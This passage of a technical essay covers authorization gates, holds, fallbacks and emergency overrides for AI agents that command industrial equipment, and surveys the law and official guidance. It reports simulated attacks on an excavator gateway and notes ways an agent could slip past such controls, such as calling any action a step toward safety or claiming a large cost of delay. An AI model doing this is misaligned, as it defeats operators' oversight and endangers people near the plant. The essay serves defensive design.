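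The laboratory runs the oven that supplies the atoms on a separate connection and gives the agent no interface to it. This is one of its simplest precautions and needs no simulator. A plant can protect the tank's overfill shut-off the same way, by never connecting it to the agent.

### Authorization for a simulated excavator

The laboratory's filter decides before a program starts. *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues, 2026) also covers permission withdrawn during the action. In its simulation, an agent proposes where an excavator of about 30 tonnes should dig and dump, and the operator sets the permitted destinations, movements and limits. After checking a proposal, a gateway issues a one-use lease for the exact motion. Immediately before the motion starts, the gateway checks the operator's current permission again and compares the machine's measured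 position with its position at approval. During the motion, software repeats the check every 10 milliseconds. If the operator closes the destination, the machine makes a planned stop and needs a new lease to continue.

The researchers ran 552 attack cases and 120 harmless ones through several versions of the gateway. In 48 of the attack cases, no version could have produced an unauthorized start, so only the other 504 were informative.

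| Checks | Unauthorized starts |
|---|---|
| None | 504 |
| Physical feasibility only | 504 |
| Permitted destinations and limits | 240 |
| Everything at approval, only the lease's validity at the start | 120 |
| Everything at approval, current permission and exact position at the start | 0 |
| The same, with a tolerance for position | 0 |

Checking physical feasibility alone stopped none of these attacks, because a machine may be physically able to perform a forbidden motion. For the same reason, good telemetry cannot replace an authorization at the tank. The 120 starts in the fourth row are the best evidence here for a full re-check on release. In those cases, the permission, the motion or the machine's state had changed after approval, but the gateway checked only whether the lease was genuine, unexpired and unused.

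Requiring exactly the same position also stopped every attack, but it rejected 24 of the 120 harmless cases because the machine had drifted by 4 millimeters. The version with a tolerance accepted all 120. A plant needs a tolerance too. If the supervisor approves at a level of 3.00 m and the tank stands at 3.02 m on release, the enforcement point should recalculate the available time rather than reject the request over the difference.

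The gateway's checks typically took 0.50 milliseconds, and 95% took no more than 2.58, roughly in line with Das's estimate. Simulated attackers who adapted to the gateway's decisions and stated reasons failed in all 5,120 attempts against the complete version. They succeeded in every campaign against the versions that did not recheck everything at the start. Telling an agent why the gateway refused is therefore much less risky when the checks behind the refusal are sound.

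When the operator closed the dump site during a motion, a gateway that checked only at the start let the excavator drop up to 1.23 m³ of soil there. With continuous checks, the maximum fell to 0.33 m³, and no soil fell on the closed site if the closure came before dumping began. The better way to stop depended on what the machine was doing. When it was frozen in place during a swing, the loaded arm swung back by up to 24.9 degrees and took 6.3 seconds to settle, compared with 0.05 degrees and 2.1 seconds for the planned stop. During dumping, freezing spilled slightly less soil than the planned stop.

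All of these results come from simulation, where the excavator paused while the software calculated its stop. That calculation typically took 142 milliseconds, during which a real machine would have kept moving. The researchers assumed trustworthy sensors and clocks and no direct access to the actuators, so their results do not cover a falsified level reading or an open Modbus connection.

The sequence of lease, re-check and new lease can carry over to a plant almost unchanged, but the stopping motion cannot. If the supervisor withdraws permission while the tank is filling at 320 m³/h, freezing the inlet valve would let the water keep rising. The PLC has to return the setpoint to 200 m³/h, or close the inlet if the outlet pump has stopped. Engineers should define and test a stop for each action before the enforcement point may allow that action.

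## When is waiting more dangerous than acting?

Suppose the tank agent's forecast is right. At 12:01 demand rises to 320 m³/h, but the supervisor has not answered, so the enforcement point holds the request and the inflow stays at 200. The tank loses 120 m³/h, and its level falls by 0.1 m a minute. By 12:06, when the hold turns into a denial, the level has fallen from 3.0 to 2.5 m. If the outlet pump has to stop at 1.0 m to avoid running dry, customers lose water at 12:21, even though nobody sent a wrong command.

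The physical process keeps running while an AI agent holds a command. Refusing to act when in doubt is safe only if the plant can stay as it is until someone resolves the doubt.

### The 2003 blackout: a power cut that nobody ordered

On 14 August 2003, a power failure spread from Ohio across eight US states and Ontario. The official investigation's *Interim Report* (2003) estimates that it affected 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand. Parts of the United States had no power for two days. The final report, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, traces the start to FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility whose operators did not know their alarms had failed.

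FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14. At 14:32 a neighboring utility called about a line that had briefly shut off, but the FirstEnergy operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the information. When the server running the alarm software failed, the program moved to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. IT staff restarted the main server by 15:08 and saw its programs running, but they did not ask the control room whether the alarms worked. The alarms were still frozen, and the system had no way to warn operators of that. NERC, the North American grid reliability organization, found in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) that more than 90 minutes passed before the operators began to suspect they had lost their alarms.

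Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and shut off. The first failed at 44% of its emergency rating. Each failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines, and the next two failed at 88% and 93%. By about 15:46, only load shedding, which means deliberately cutting off some customers to keep the rest of the grid running, might still have prevented the blackout. According to the task force, operators would have had to cut at least 1,500 MW around Cleveland and Akron. Nobody tried, and it may already have been too late. A milder measure, canceling all the power sales that passed through the area, would have relieved the next critical line by only 4%. That line failed at 16:06, and the blackout spread out of control.

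The 1,500 MW cut would have been about 2.4% of the demand that eventually lost power. If harm is proportional to the megawatts lost and both outages last equally long, the cut would have been worth making if it reduced the chance of the larger blackout by more than about 2.4 percentage points. This calculation relies on hindsight, because operators who believed the grid was healthy had no reason to consider a cut.

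A rule requiring a working alarm system before every high-impact action would also have held the load cut. But checking the alarms could have revealed that they were frozen more than an hour before anyone noticed. When an enforcement point finds evidence missing, it should alert the operators as well as refuse the agent. The agent should also be free to warn people while its request is on hold. FirstEnergy's system generally kept collecting valid measurements after the alarms failed, so software that read them continuously might have reported the lost lines.

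Recovering missing evidence can also be risky. After the control room told IT staff about the alarms at 15:42, they discussed restarting the whole system. The operators decided against it because the grid was already precarious and they would have had even fewer functions during the restart.

### Protections that never wait for the agent

The safety instrumented system (SIS) and the ordinary controllers have to work without the agent or its evidence. If the tank reaches 4.5 m, the overfill shut-off closes the inlet even if the authorization service is offline and the incident register is unreachable. The PLC's automatic rule for missing readings also works without them. CISA's voluntary guidance advises that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in OT.

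The security standard IEC 62443-3-3 includes a related principle that, broadly, security measures should not impair essential functions, meaning those that protect health, safety and the environment and keep the equipment available. The standard allows exceptions based on a risk assessment, so an owner should read the exact clause before relying on one. The principle predates AI agents, but it has clear consequences for an enforcement point.

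- The enforcement point belongs on the agent's route to the controller, not on the operator's. If it crashes, the agent loses access but the operator can still close the inlet.
- The rule that a recorder must confirm each entry before a command runs applies to the agent's commands, not to an operator's emergency stop.
- A lockout after several failed logins must not shut operators out of the screen they need in an emergency.

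Holding an agent's request to save energy or smooth the flow does not normally breach the principle, because the plant can run without that improvement. Holding requests becomes a problem when the owner has removed the older controls and only the agent adjusts the inflow, because the agent is then part of an essential function that every hold interrupts.

An automatic protective relay can correctly protect its own line and still make things worse for the rest of the grid. During the 2003 blackout, relays disconnected lines and generators to save them from damage, and the blackout spread as they did so.

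### Less evidence for a step toward safety

If the tank is filling and the inflow is at 320 m³/h, a request to lower the inflow to 200 m³/h should not have to meet the same conditions as the request that raised it. Lowering the inflow by mistake usually means losing some supply, but wrongly refusing to lower it may flood a building. The table, like the decision table for holds and denials, is an engineering proposal, and it shows how an owner might treat the two requests.

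| Evidence | Raising the inflow from 200 to 320 | Lowering it from 320 to 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | Valid once, for ten minutes | A standing permission, down to 200 and no lower |
| Approval | The supervisor decides first | The supervisor learns of it at once and can reverse it |
| Telemetry | A live level reading | An older reading, unless it shows the tank nearly empty |
| Incident record | Any relevant open entry can stop it | Only a suspected intrusion or a risk of running dry stops it |

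The enforcement point must take the direction of the action from a list that engineers drew up, because an agent could otherwise describe any action as a step toward safety. A suspected intrusion still stops the agent, since operators and the PLC can lower the inflow without it. The limit of 200 m³/h keeps an intruder who controls the agent from using the easier path to cut off the town's water. The owner should also limit how often the agent may use that path.

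Which action is safe depends on the hazard. Fully closing the tank's inlet prevents an overflow, but at an outflow of 200 m³/h the level drops from 3.0 m to the pump's limit of 1.0 m in 12 minutes. Customers and firefighters who rely on the same supply then have no water. In a chemical reactor that needs constant cooling, stopping every pump may be the most dangerous command available.

A unit can also reach its safe state and still suffer a long outage. Help Net Security's *The energy sector's OT cybersecurity talent is retiring faster than it can be replaced* (2026) describes a chemical plant that ransomware forces into a safe state. Nobody is hurt, but the plant can't restart for weeks because its systems are encrypted. Shankar Somasundaram, whose company keeps inventories of industrial devices, told the publication that some recoveries had run months over schedule. Plants often need the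 original manufacturer on site, which can mean a two-week wait. Restarting is also dangerous, and the Texas City explosion happened during a restart.

Engineers therefore have to define the safe state separately for each unit. The definition should include the setting of every valve and pump, the danger those settings prevent, how long the unit can stay in that state, what neighboring units depend on it for, and how to restart it. For the tank, the safe state might be inflow equal to outflow, with the inlet closed only when the level is above 4.5 m or the outlet pump has stopped.

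### A fallback for every hold

Each hold needs a stated fallback, which is what the plant does during the hold and after it ends. The basic options are to keep the last setpoint, return to conventional control, or hand the unit to a person. CISA advises owners to set thresholds at which an AI-enabled process goes back to non-AI systems, and to ensure that AI systems can fail without disrupting critical operations. It also recommends updating the plant's existing safety and incident procedures to cover the new ways an AI system can fail and how to bypass or replace it.

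| Situation at the tank | Fallback | When it stops being safe |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wants more inflow and the supervisor has not answered | Keep 200 m³/h | After 18 minutes, if demand is 320 m³/h |
| The inflow is at 320 m³/h and readings stop | The PLC lowers the setpoint to 200 m³/h | When demand or the outlet pump changes |
| The two level sensors disagree | An operator measures the level and sets the inflow | When the operator has to leave or cannot keep up |

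The 18-minute limit is calculated in the same way as the age limit for readings. The level can fall 2.0 m before the pump has to stop, or 1.9 m after allowing for a possible sensor error of 0.1 m. At 0.1 m a minute, that fall takes 19 minutes, and raising the inflow takes 1 minute, which leaves 18. If the request is still unresolved, the PLC's older level program should take over before the 18 minutes are up and raise the inflow using its own tested rules.

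Keeping the last setpoint is the easiest fallback to program and to get wrong. It is harmless while inflow and outflow match, but if the connection fails just after the agent raises the inflow, the tank keeps filling. The choice of fallback therefore depends on both the agent's request and what the plant is doing when the hold begins.

A denial needs a fallback as much as a hold does. The agent's request ends at 12:06, but the tank keeps losing water. When the enforcement point reports the denial to the supervisor, it should include how many minutes remain. Handing the unit to a person works only if that person knows about the handover, accepts it and has time to act, so an alert on a screen nobody is watching leaves no one in charge of the tank.

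Engineers should test each fallback with the agent and the enforcement point switched off, because a fault in either may be why the plant needs the fallback.

### What does a hold cost?

For losses of money and equipment, an owner can compare the benefit of waiting with its price. Waiting pays if

(chance of harm now − chance of harm with the evidence) × size of the harm > cost per minute × minutes of delay

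Suppose an action has a 2% chance of causing a $5 million loss, and running a missing sensor check first would reduce that chance to 0.2%. The check is then worth 1.8% of $5 million, or $90,000. If each minute of delay costs $3,000, waiting for the check is worthwhile only if it takes less than 30 minutes. A 10-minute hold would cost $30,000, but a 40-minute hold would cost $120,000, which is more than the check is worth.

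These figures are assumptions, but the cost of delay is plausible. A Palo Alto Networks survey of more than 1,600 security and operations leaders put the average cost of unplanned downtime at $288,563 an hour (Help Net Security, *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment*, 2026). That is about $4,800 a minute, which would shorten the break-even time to just under 19 minutes. The survey covered large operators, and Palo Alto Networks sells security products. The figure is also for a stopped plant, whereas most plants keep running while one setpoint change waits, so an ordinary hold should cost much less.

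The simple formula ignores the chance that the evidence never arrives and any danger that waiting itself creates. Either can make waiting the worse choice. If there is only a one-in-four chance that the technician finishes the sensor check within 10 minutes, the average benefit of waiting falls to $22,500, less than the $30,000 it costs. If a 10-minute hold also adds a 1% chance of a $7 million loss, for instance because a furnace cools and cracks, its average cost rises to $100,000, more than the $90,000 benefit of a completed check.

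Repeating the calculation every few minutes is also a mistake. Suppose a technician keeps promising a reading in five minutes. Each time, another five minutes costs $15,000 and the reading still seems to be worth $90,000, so waiting looks right again. After an hour, the delay has cost $180,000 and the reading still hasn't arrived. The owner should set the time limit in advance, before anyone is hoping that the next call will bring the reading.

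The result is only as accurate as the estimated probabilities. If the true risk is 1% instead of 2%, and the check reduces it to 0.1%, the check is worth $45,000 and the break-even time halves to 15 minutes. Few plants know these probabilities that precisely, so the formula is better for setting time limits for whole classes of action than for deciding a single request. The agent must not supply the numbers, because it could justify almost any action by predicting a large loss from delay.

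An owner must not use this calculation to trade injuries against money. Suppose the missing item is confirmation that the crew has left the trench downstream of the tank. If injuries were given a dollar value, a high enough cost of delay would make raising the flow the better choice under the formula, even with people still in the trench. The company would save money while the crew bore a risk they hadn't agreed to. A plant also knows the chance of a rare fatal accident less well than any other number in the calculation, and a small error in it could get someone killed.

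Companies weigh costs when they decide how much protection to build, but they can do so openly and with time to hear from the people at risk. During operation, protecting people should be a fixed condition. Software or operators first exclude every option that exposes someone to a risk above the plant's limits, then compare the costs of the remaining options. Sometimes waiting also endangers people, for example when a hospital depends on the water. The supervisor then has to compare one risk to people with another, and should not consider the cost of downtime.

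### Emergency overrides

No set of rules will cover every emergency, so a plant needs a way to act without evidence it would normally require. An emergency override lets a person release a command despite a hold or missing evidence. It is broader than the exception to dual approval for urgent safety actions because it can replace several kinds of evidence at once. The following rules are an engineering proposal.

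Only people on a short list, such as the shift supervisor and one deputy, should be able to invoke the override, and each should use their own account or a physical key. The agent may report an emergency and suggest a command, but it can't invoke the override. Whoever invokes it takes responsibility for the specific command and states which evidence is missing.

An override does not disable the safety instrumented system (SIS), remove a worker's lock or permit values beyond what the equipment can withstand. If the recorder has failed, the operator can act first and write the entry on paper afterwards.

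The override might expire after 15 minutes, and extending it should require a new decision. Once it expires, the person can no longer issue commands under it, but the software must not reverse commands already carried out. Automatically returning to the old setpoint during an emergency could undo the action that was keeping the tank safe.

Within a day or so of an override, the plant has someone other than the person who invoked it check what was missing, what happened to the process and whether the normal route would have been fast enough. The reviewer then assigns someone to fix whatever made the override necessary.

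Overrides by phone need particular care. Help Net Security reports that staff often approve field changes and after-hours remote access by phone or radio because they recognize the caller's voice, and that voice-cloning tools now need less recorded speech to make a convincing copy. One in five respondents to the SANS survey on AI threats had encountered deepfake social engineering aimed at site staff. An operator who gets an urgent call to open a valve should hang up and call the supervisor back on a number from the plant's own list. The same precaution applies when a caller gives an approval that is missing from the screen.

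If operators routinely override the evidence rule, it will prevent little harm. Suppose the enforcement point holds 50 requests a month, 5 of which would cause harm. If operators override 40 of the 50 without being able to tell which are harmful, an average of 4 harmful requests will get through. The rule will then prevent about one harmful action a month while delaying the other 49 requests.

An override that saves ten minutes on every shift could easily become a workaround that staff stop noticing. Marco Ayala, an industrial security specialist who inspects plants, told Help Net Security that the problems staff had most commonly stopped noticing were unlocked panels and a steady build-up of temporary workarounds on security controls. He was not describing AI agents, and one inspector's experience doesn't establish how common these problems are.

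Punishing people for overrides could make them hesitate in a real emergency. Frequent overrides more often point to a bad rule or neglected equipment. If operators use an override every Monday because the same level sensor is broken, the plant should fix the sensor. If they keep overriding the limit on one harmless setpoint, the engineers may have set the operating envelope too narrowly.

### Can people still run the plant by hand?

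Handing control to a person does not work as a fallback if nobody can run the process. Only 15% of practitioners in the 2026 SANS survey were confident they could run operations manually and safely for more than 48 hours. Another 34% described themselves as partially capable, according to Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026). The survey, SANS Institute's *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* (2026), has sponsors and relies on self-assessment, so even some of the 15% may not have tested their ability to do this.

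Security chiefs were far more optimistic, but they were asked about a complete compromise of office IT, while the practitioners had to imagine losing centralized control as well. Of the chiefs, 38% expected to run indefinitely on isolated control systems and 62% expected to manage temporarily by hand. Yet only 14% reported routine technical testing. Their exercises required IT security staff in 83% of cases but plant managers and frontline operators in only 58%, although the managers and operators would have to keep the process going.

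A serious incident can last much longer than 48 hours. Michael Hoffman reports that almost 20% of incidents in the previous year's SANS survey took more than a month to remediate. A written plan may not be enough either. An older SANS Institute survey found that 56% of organizations had a documented, exercised plan for running in a reduced or manual capacity during a cyber incident. The question did not cover how long they could do so, so the two figures do not show a decline.

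The 15% probably understates how many plants could manage without an AI agent. Manual mode in the survey meant working without centralized control, whereas a plant that switches off its agent still has its PLCs and operator screens. At the tank, an operator would set the inflow on the screen, as operators did before the plant had an agent. Losing the agent becomes more like losing centralized control when the owner retires the old level program, or when the only people who understood it leave. In the 2026 survey, 68% said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response or create a severe operational risk.

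SANS recommends testing resilience plans at least once a year with the operators who would run manual mode, Infosecurity Magazine reports. Among organizations that tested annually and had fully built control systems into their recovery planning, 46% expected to bring their most critical facility back within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. Better-run companies may be more likely to test, so the tests may not explain the whole difference. A plant with an agent can start smaller by switching the agent off for one ordinary shift a month and letting the operators run the tank from the screen. On some of those shifts, they can measure the level and turn the inlet valve by hand. If they can't keep the level between its limits on a quiet day, the owner should not list "hand over to a person" as the fallback for a hold.

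## What do laws, standards and official guidance require?

Most of the checks described so far for the tank agent are engineering proposals. Whether an owner must adopt any of them depends on the country, the industry and what the agent changes. A waterworks, a refinery and a power company could have quite different legal duties even if they connected the same agent to the same kind of controller.

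### Four degrees of force

Laws bind everyone they cover, and a regulator or court can penalize a breach. Examples are the European Union's AI Act and the workplace rules of OSHA, the US safety agency. Mandatory sector standards bind one industry because a law backs them. The main example here is the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) series, which NERC writes for the North American power grid. Voluntary standards, such as IEC 62443 on control system security, bind an owner only if a contract or regulation adopts them. Guidance is official advice that an owner may choose not to follow.

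Ignoring official guidance can still be awkward. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) advises organizations to anticipate growing compliance expectations for AI agents and to build defensible records of how they reduce the risks. A law firm profits from such expectations, but an owner would probably have to explain after an accident why it ignored published advice.

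For control systems that the US military owns, the Department of Defense treats its cybersecurity instructions and its requirements guide for control systems as authoritative. Its list of zero trust outcomes is only advice to help owners adapt those requirements to their equipment.

### Binding rules on plant changes, repairs and grid systems

Regulators often revise binding rules, so readers need to check the clauses and deadlines in this outline against the official texts before relying on them as the law in October 2026.

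The US rules predate AI agents and apply to an agent only because of what it does. OSHA's process-safety rule covers plants that hold large quantities of listed dangerous chemicals. It does not cover the water tank, but it may cover a waterworks that stores enough chlorine. At a covered plant, the duty to review changes would apply to connecting the agent, but generally not to changing a setpoint within established limits.

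The process-safety rule also requires the employer to begin investigating within 48 hours any incident that caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic release, which includes near misses. But this duty doesn't require anyone to consult the resulting report before issuing the next command. A separate clause on defective equipment comes closer to requiring a pause in operation. The employer must correct a deficiency that is outside acceptable limits before using the equipment further, or take other steps to keep the operation safe until the repair. A stuck level sensor at a covered plant could trigger this clause whether a person or an agent was about to act.

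Lockout/tagout rules are a rare case in which the law requires a check of the physical state immediately before acting. After applying the lock, the worker must verify that the machine is cut off from its energy sources before starting the repair. This duty protects the person at the machine but places no condition on remote commands. An agent could still send a start signal to a locked pump, so the lock has to prevent the pump from starting.

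The CIP standards apply to the larger parts of the grid. CIP-010 requires owners to authorize and document configuration changes to covered systems, and CIP-007 requires them to log security events such as logins. Installing an agent on a covered server would usually be a configuration change, but opening a breaker is ordinary operation. The standards therefore control how an agent is installed and given access more tightly than what it does afterward. If an agent with valid access opened the wrong breaker, the security log might show only a successful login.

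### The EU AI Act and the meaning of "safety component"

The AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic, or in critical digital infrastructure. The duties for these systems now apply from 2 December 2027.

A high-risk system must record events automatically, and the organization using it must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The system's design must let people understand, override and stop it, and that organization must assign this oversight to competent people. None of these duties requires a person to approve each command. For most systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometrics, the Act requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but it has no similar requirement for waterworks.

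It is uncertain whether the tank agent would count as a safety component. Under the wording adopted in 2024, the term includes a component whose failure endangers people or property, and a wrong setpoint could flood a building. The Act's explanatory text, however, describes safety components of critical infrastructure as those that protect it directly but are not needed for it to function, such as systems that monitor water pressure. An agent that only matches inflow to demand does not protect the tank in this sense. The owner needs a legal opinion before connecting the agent, because the answer determines whether the logging and oversight duties apply.

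### Reporting deadlines

Several laws require reports after an incident.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NERC CIP-008 | Owners and operators of covered grid systems | One hour after determining that a reportable cyber incident occurred |
| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | Essential and important organizations, including energy and water suppliers | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month later |
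| CIRCIA, a US law of 2022 | Covered critical infrastructure organizations | 72 hours for a covered incident, 24 hours for a ransom payment |
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems | Two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, 15 for most other serious incidents |

NIS2 binds companies through national laws, so the details differ between countries. CIRCIA's reporting duty begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in 2024 and later postponed the final version to 2026, so owners should check whether the duty has begun.

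These reporting deadlines were mostly written with attackers in mind. NERC's definition of a cyber incident, for example, covers malicious acts and suspicious events. If the tank overflows because the agent misread the demand forecast while using its own valid key, the owner may need a lawyer to determine whether anyone has a duty to report it. The owner also can't classify the event without knowing what the agent did, so action records are useful even where no law requires them.

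A report to a regulator does not automatically reach the enforcement point. The owner could notify the authorities of an intrusion in the morning and still let the agent write to the affected controller that afternoon. Each report should therefore also create an entry in the plant's own incident register.

### The December 2025 principles for AI in OT

The guidance that CISA and its partners published in December 2025 explicitly covers AI agents in operational technology (OT). According to its disclaimer, all actions under the guidance are voluntary and existing legal duties remain unchanged.

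The agencies advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", but they don't specify which decisions count. They use "safety" to mean protection from physical harm. Deciding whether to close the tank's overfill shut-off is clearly a safety decision, while raising the inflow to meet demand looks like ordinary control unless the level is near the limit. In the preceding sentence, the agencies warn more broadly that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently. An owner who kept language models out of only the obvious safety decisions might follow the advice literally but would disregard that warning.

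The agencies suggest two ways to keep a person in the loop on approvals. Recommendations from a passive system can go through the plant's existing change process. When AI actively updates control logic, engineers can build in points where a person intervenes, triggered by a safety threshold, a different sensor or a change of state. The second method lets some changes proceed without individual approval, much as an operating envelope does, and leaves engineers to decide where to put those points.

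The agencies' advice on logging is firmer. Owners should list their AI components, log inputs and outputs with time stamps, and give the AI an identity in the log that differs from ordinary user and machine identifiers. An agent that works through an engineer's open session does not have this separate identity. The agencies add that regulators may require a robust audit trail of AI decisions, which is difficult to produce.

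The guidance provides little detail on authorization. It calls for clear roles and responsibilities, and for sending new connections through the plant's approved remote-access equipment. It has no equivalent of a grant that specifies one device, a range of values and an end time. Its thresholds for returning to conventional control are based on poor AI performance, so they would not catch an unapproved command from an agent that performs well on every measure.

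Both of the document's worked examples concern predictive maintenance, and in the one on monitoring, the AI can only read OT data. For an agent that writes to a controller, which is more dangerous, the document offers only general principles. That is understandable in guidance for every industry, but it leaves each plant to do the hardest design work itself.

The agencies acknowledge that international technical standards for AI are broadly designed for office IT, and that AI systems may not meet the safety certifications that critical infrastructure requires. They point owners to three documents from ETSI, a European standards body, on securing AI models and their supply chains.

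Contracts can turn some of this advice into obligations. CISA suggests that vendors disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. The contract should also specify when the operator can switch AI features off. If the waterworks had these terms in its contract, a vendor that discovered a unit-conversion error in its agent would have to report the error before it reached the inflow controller.

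### The April 2026 zero trust guide

Zero trust security means assuming an intruder may already be inside the network and checking every request for access. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with four US departments and agencies, applies this approach to industrial equipment. The guide is mainly for federal organizations, although any plant can use it. It does not discuss AI, but it is more useful on authorization than the AI principles because it covers access in much more detail.

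The guide describes read and write permissions for individual data points in a PLC. With these, the tank agent could be allowed to read only the level and write only the inflow setpoint. The guide also recommends granting privileged access only when someone needs it and for a limited time. These two measures correspond to the tag, start and expiry fields of an authorization. Neither limits the value written, so an agent with permission to write the setpoint until 12:10 could write 3,200 instead of 320.

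The guide recommends a second login factor for changes to firmware or control logic on critical systems, and notes that physical access commonly serves as one. An agent can't physically turn a key, so following this recommendation means a person must take part in every such change, unless someone stores the second factor where the agent can use it.

Configuration changes should go through a formal process. A review board considers the engineering, safety, the physical limits of the equipment, the effect on operations and later maintenance. Management then formally authorizes the change, and staff make a full backup immediately before and after it. CISA includes updates to access policies in this process. By that standard, widening the agent's write permissions also needs a safety review.

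Some of the guide's advice suits people better than agents. It allows operators in some plants to share privileged accounts, which can work when a supervisor knows who is on shift. But an agent using the same account could not be told apart from the operators, contrary to the December advice. The guide also recommends digital signatures over full encryption, partly because an expired certificate then need not stop operations. That makes sense for an operator's screen, but an agent's command should be refused if its certificate has expired, since the plant can usually run without the agent's improvement.

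The guide gives priority to availability throughout. It calls emergency access non-negotiable and suggests short-lived, strictly audited emergency accounts, with set procedures for when a security control could affect safety or supply. Logs of all privileged sessions should be stored outside the OT network, and the connection that carries them should not allow access back in.

The guide comes closest to a rule about open incidents in its advice on containment. An owner who detects a compromise on a safety network can limit the harm to financial loss by shutting down early, but may choose to keep running if the compromise is on a disconnected engineering workstation. CISA leaves each plant to fill in the rest of this decision matrix. A waterworks could, for instance, add a row under which the agent loses write access and operators continue by hand if a suspicious script is found on the tank's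 PLC.

### The guidance of May and October 2026

CISA (2026) announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* on 1 May, together with the NSA and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes the 30-page document as the five countries' first cybersecurity guidance specifically on agents. It covers agents, such as the tank agent, that are built on language models and interpret information, make decisions and act on their own. According to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026), it addresses organizations that deploy and operate agents as well as those that develop them, so its intended readers include a waterworks that buys its agent.

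On 8 October, the NSA published an information sheet on zero trust for operational technology (OT). It is primarily for owners of national security systems, military networks and defense contractors' networks, but MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology* reports that it also applies to people who protect critical infrastructure elsewhere. The sheet discusses AI mainly as a source of risk. According to ExecutiveGov, the NSA warns that adding AI to OT gives new ways in to attackers, who are themselves using AI to speed up reconnaissance and exploit development.

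The sheet lists 84 activities, including 26 high-impact steps that organizations can take now, according to ExecutiveGov's *Coast Guard Task Force Takes On Zero Trust at Scale*. MeriTalk notes that the NSA's announcement set no deadline for them. A town's waterworks may treat the principles as advice, but the Department of War and the White House budget office have given the Coast Guard until September 2027 to complete its own move to zero trust.

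Anyone looking for US guidance now needs two search terms, because the December principles refer to "artificial intelligence" and the voluntary incident practices of October 2026 refer to "super intelligence".

### The four kinds of evidence compared

The table compares the binding rules with IEC 62443 and the two most detailed OT guidance documents. "None" means that a source has no such requirement for a single command.

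| Instrument and force | Why it reaches an agent | Authorization | Approval | Telemetry | Incident record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US process-safety rule (law) | Connecting the agent changes the plant | For changes to the plant | None | Defective equipment needs repair or other safeguards | Investigation afterwards |
| Lockout/tagout (law) | Its command could move a machine under repair | Normally only the worker who applied the lock removes it | None | The worker verifies isolation before the repair | None |
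| NERC CIP (mandatory sector standard) | It runs on a covered grid system | For access and configuration changes | None | None, only security events | Report afterwards |
| EU AI Act (law, duties due December 2027) | By name as an AI system, if it is a safety component | None | Oversight, without approval of each command | None, only event logs | Report afterwards |
| NIS2 and CIRCIA (law, CIRCIA once its rule applies) | It is part of a covered organization's systems | None | None | None | Report afterwards |
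| IEC 62443 (voluntary standard) | It is a software user of the control system | Permissions for each user | Dual approval at the highest security level | None | Logs of security events |
| December 2025 principles (guidance) | By name | Roles and approved connections | A person in the loop for critical actions | Safe operating bounds and alternative sensors | Response plans that cover AI failures |
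| April 2026 zero trust guide (guidance) | It is a user of the network | For each data point, for a limited time | For configuration changes | Monitoring for abnormal behavior | Owner decides what a compromise stops |

Each of the four kinds of evidence appears in at least one instrument in the table, but no instrument requires all four before a single agent action. Most of the binding rules apply when somebody alters the plant or after something has gone wrong, not when an agent issues a command.

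The table also contains no general rule for what happens when an item is missing. The clause on defective equipment and the duty to verify isolation require work to stop when something is wrong, but each covers only one kind of fault. None of the instruments distinguishes a hold from a denial, specifies who must supply the missing item, or sets a deadline for supplying it.

Suppose a European waterworks gives its agent a separate identity, assigns a trained person to oversee it, keeps the logs for six months and has a reporting procedure. The agent then raises the inflow to 320 m³/h using a 15-minute-old level reading, before the supervisor has answered the request. The owner might have met every AI-specific duty described here. General duties to run a plant safely would still apply, and a court could find the owner careless after a flood. But that judgment would be made in hindsight, and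 the engineer who configured the gateway would have had no rule to follow.

### Should an evidence rule be binding?

The people a bad command would harm often had no part in the decision to use an agent. A tank's owner saves money when the agent runs without interruptions, while the tank's neighbors and a crew working in a trench bear much of the risk. A plant that holds an agent's requests when evidence is missing also pays for delays that a less careful competitor avoids. A binding rule would remove that competitor's advantage and give a shift supervisor a requirement to cite when a manager asks why the agent is waiting.

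Few respondents to Takepoint's vendor-sponsored survey had mapped the AI decisions that could affect their process, which suggests that voluntary advice has not yet produced much preparation. A written procedure also doesn't ensure that people follow it. On Piper Alpha, people were not following the permit system and nobody was monitoring it. An inspector with legal powers might have noticed.

Regulators have good reasons to hesitate before writing a rule. They would have to base it on simulations, a few laboratory tests, and accidents that involved no AI, since no public account documents an agent changing physical equipment without authority. A detailed list of required records could become outdated within a year or two, and plants would have to keep producing records that no longer help. Such a list could also encourage empty compliance, because an owner who is legally required only to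 record an approval can comply by having an operator click "approve" 200 times a shift.

Old equipment is a further obstacle. Most OT networks operate without authentication or encryption, according to CISA, so many controllers could not check an authorization themselves. Even a committed organization can be slow to make changes. The Coast Guard, which runs OT at more than 1,500 locations, is behind schedule on zero trust. Its technical director of infrastructure told reporters that the difficulty lies in carrying out the work at that scale rather than in knowing what to do, ExecutiveGov reports. A small waterworks with one operator at night would struggle more, and might give up a useful agent or quietly leave it unregistered.

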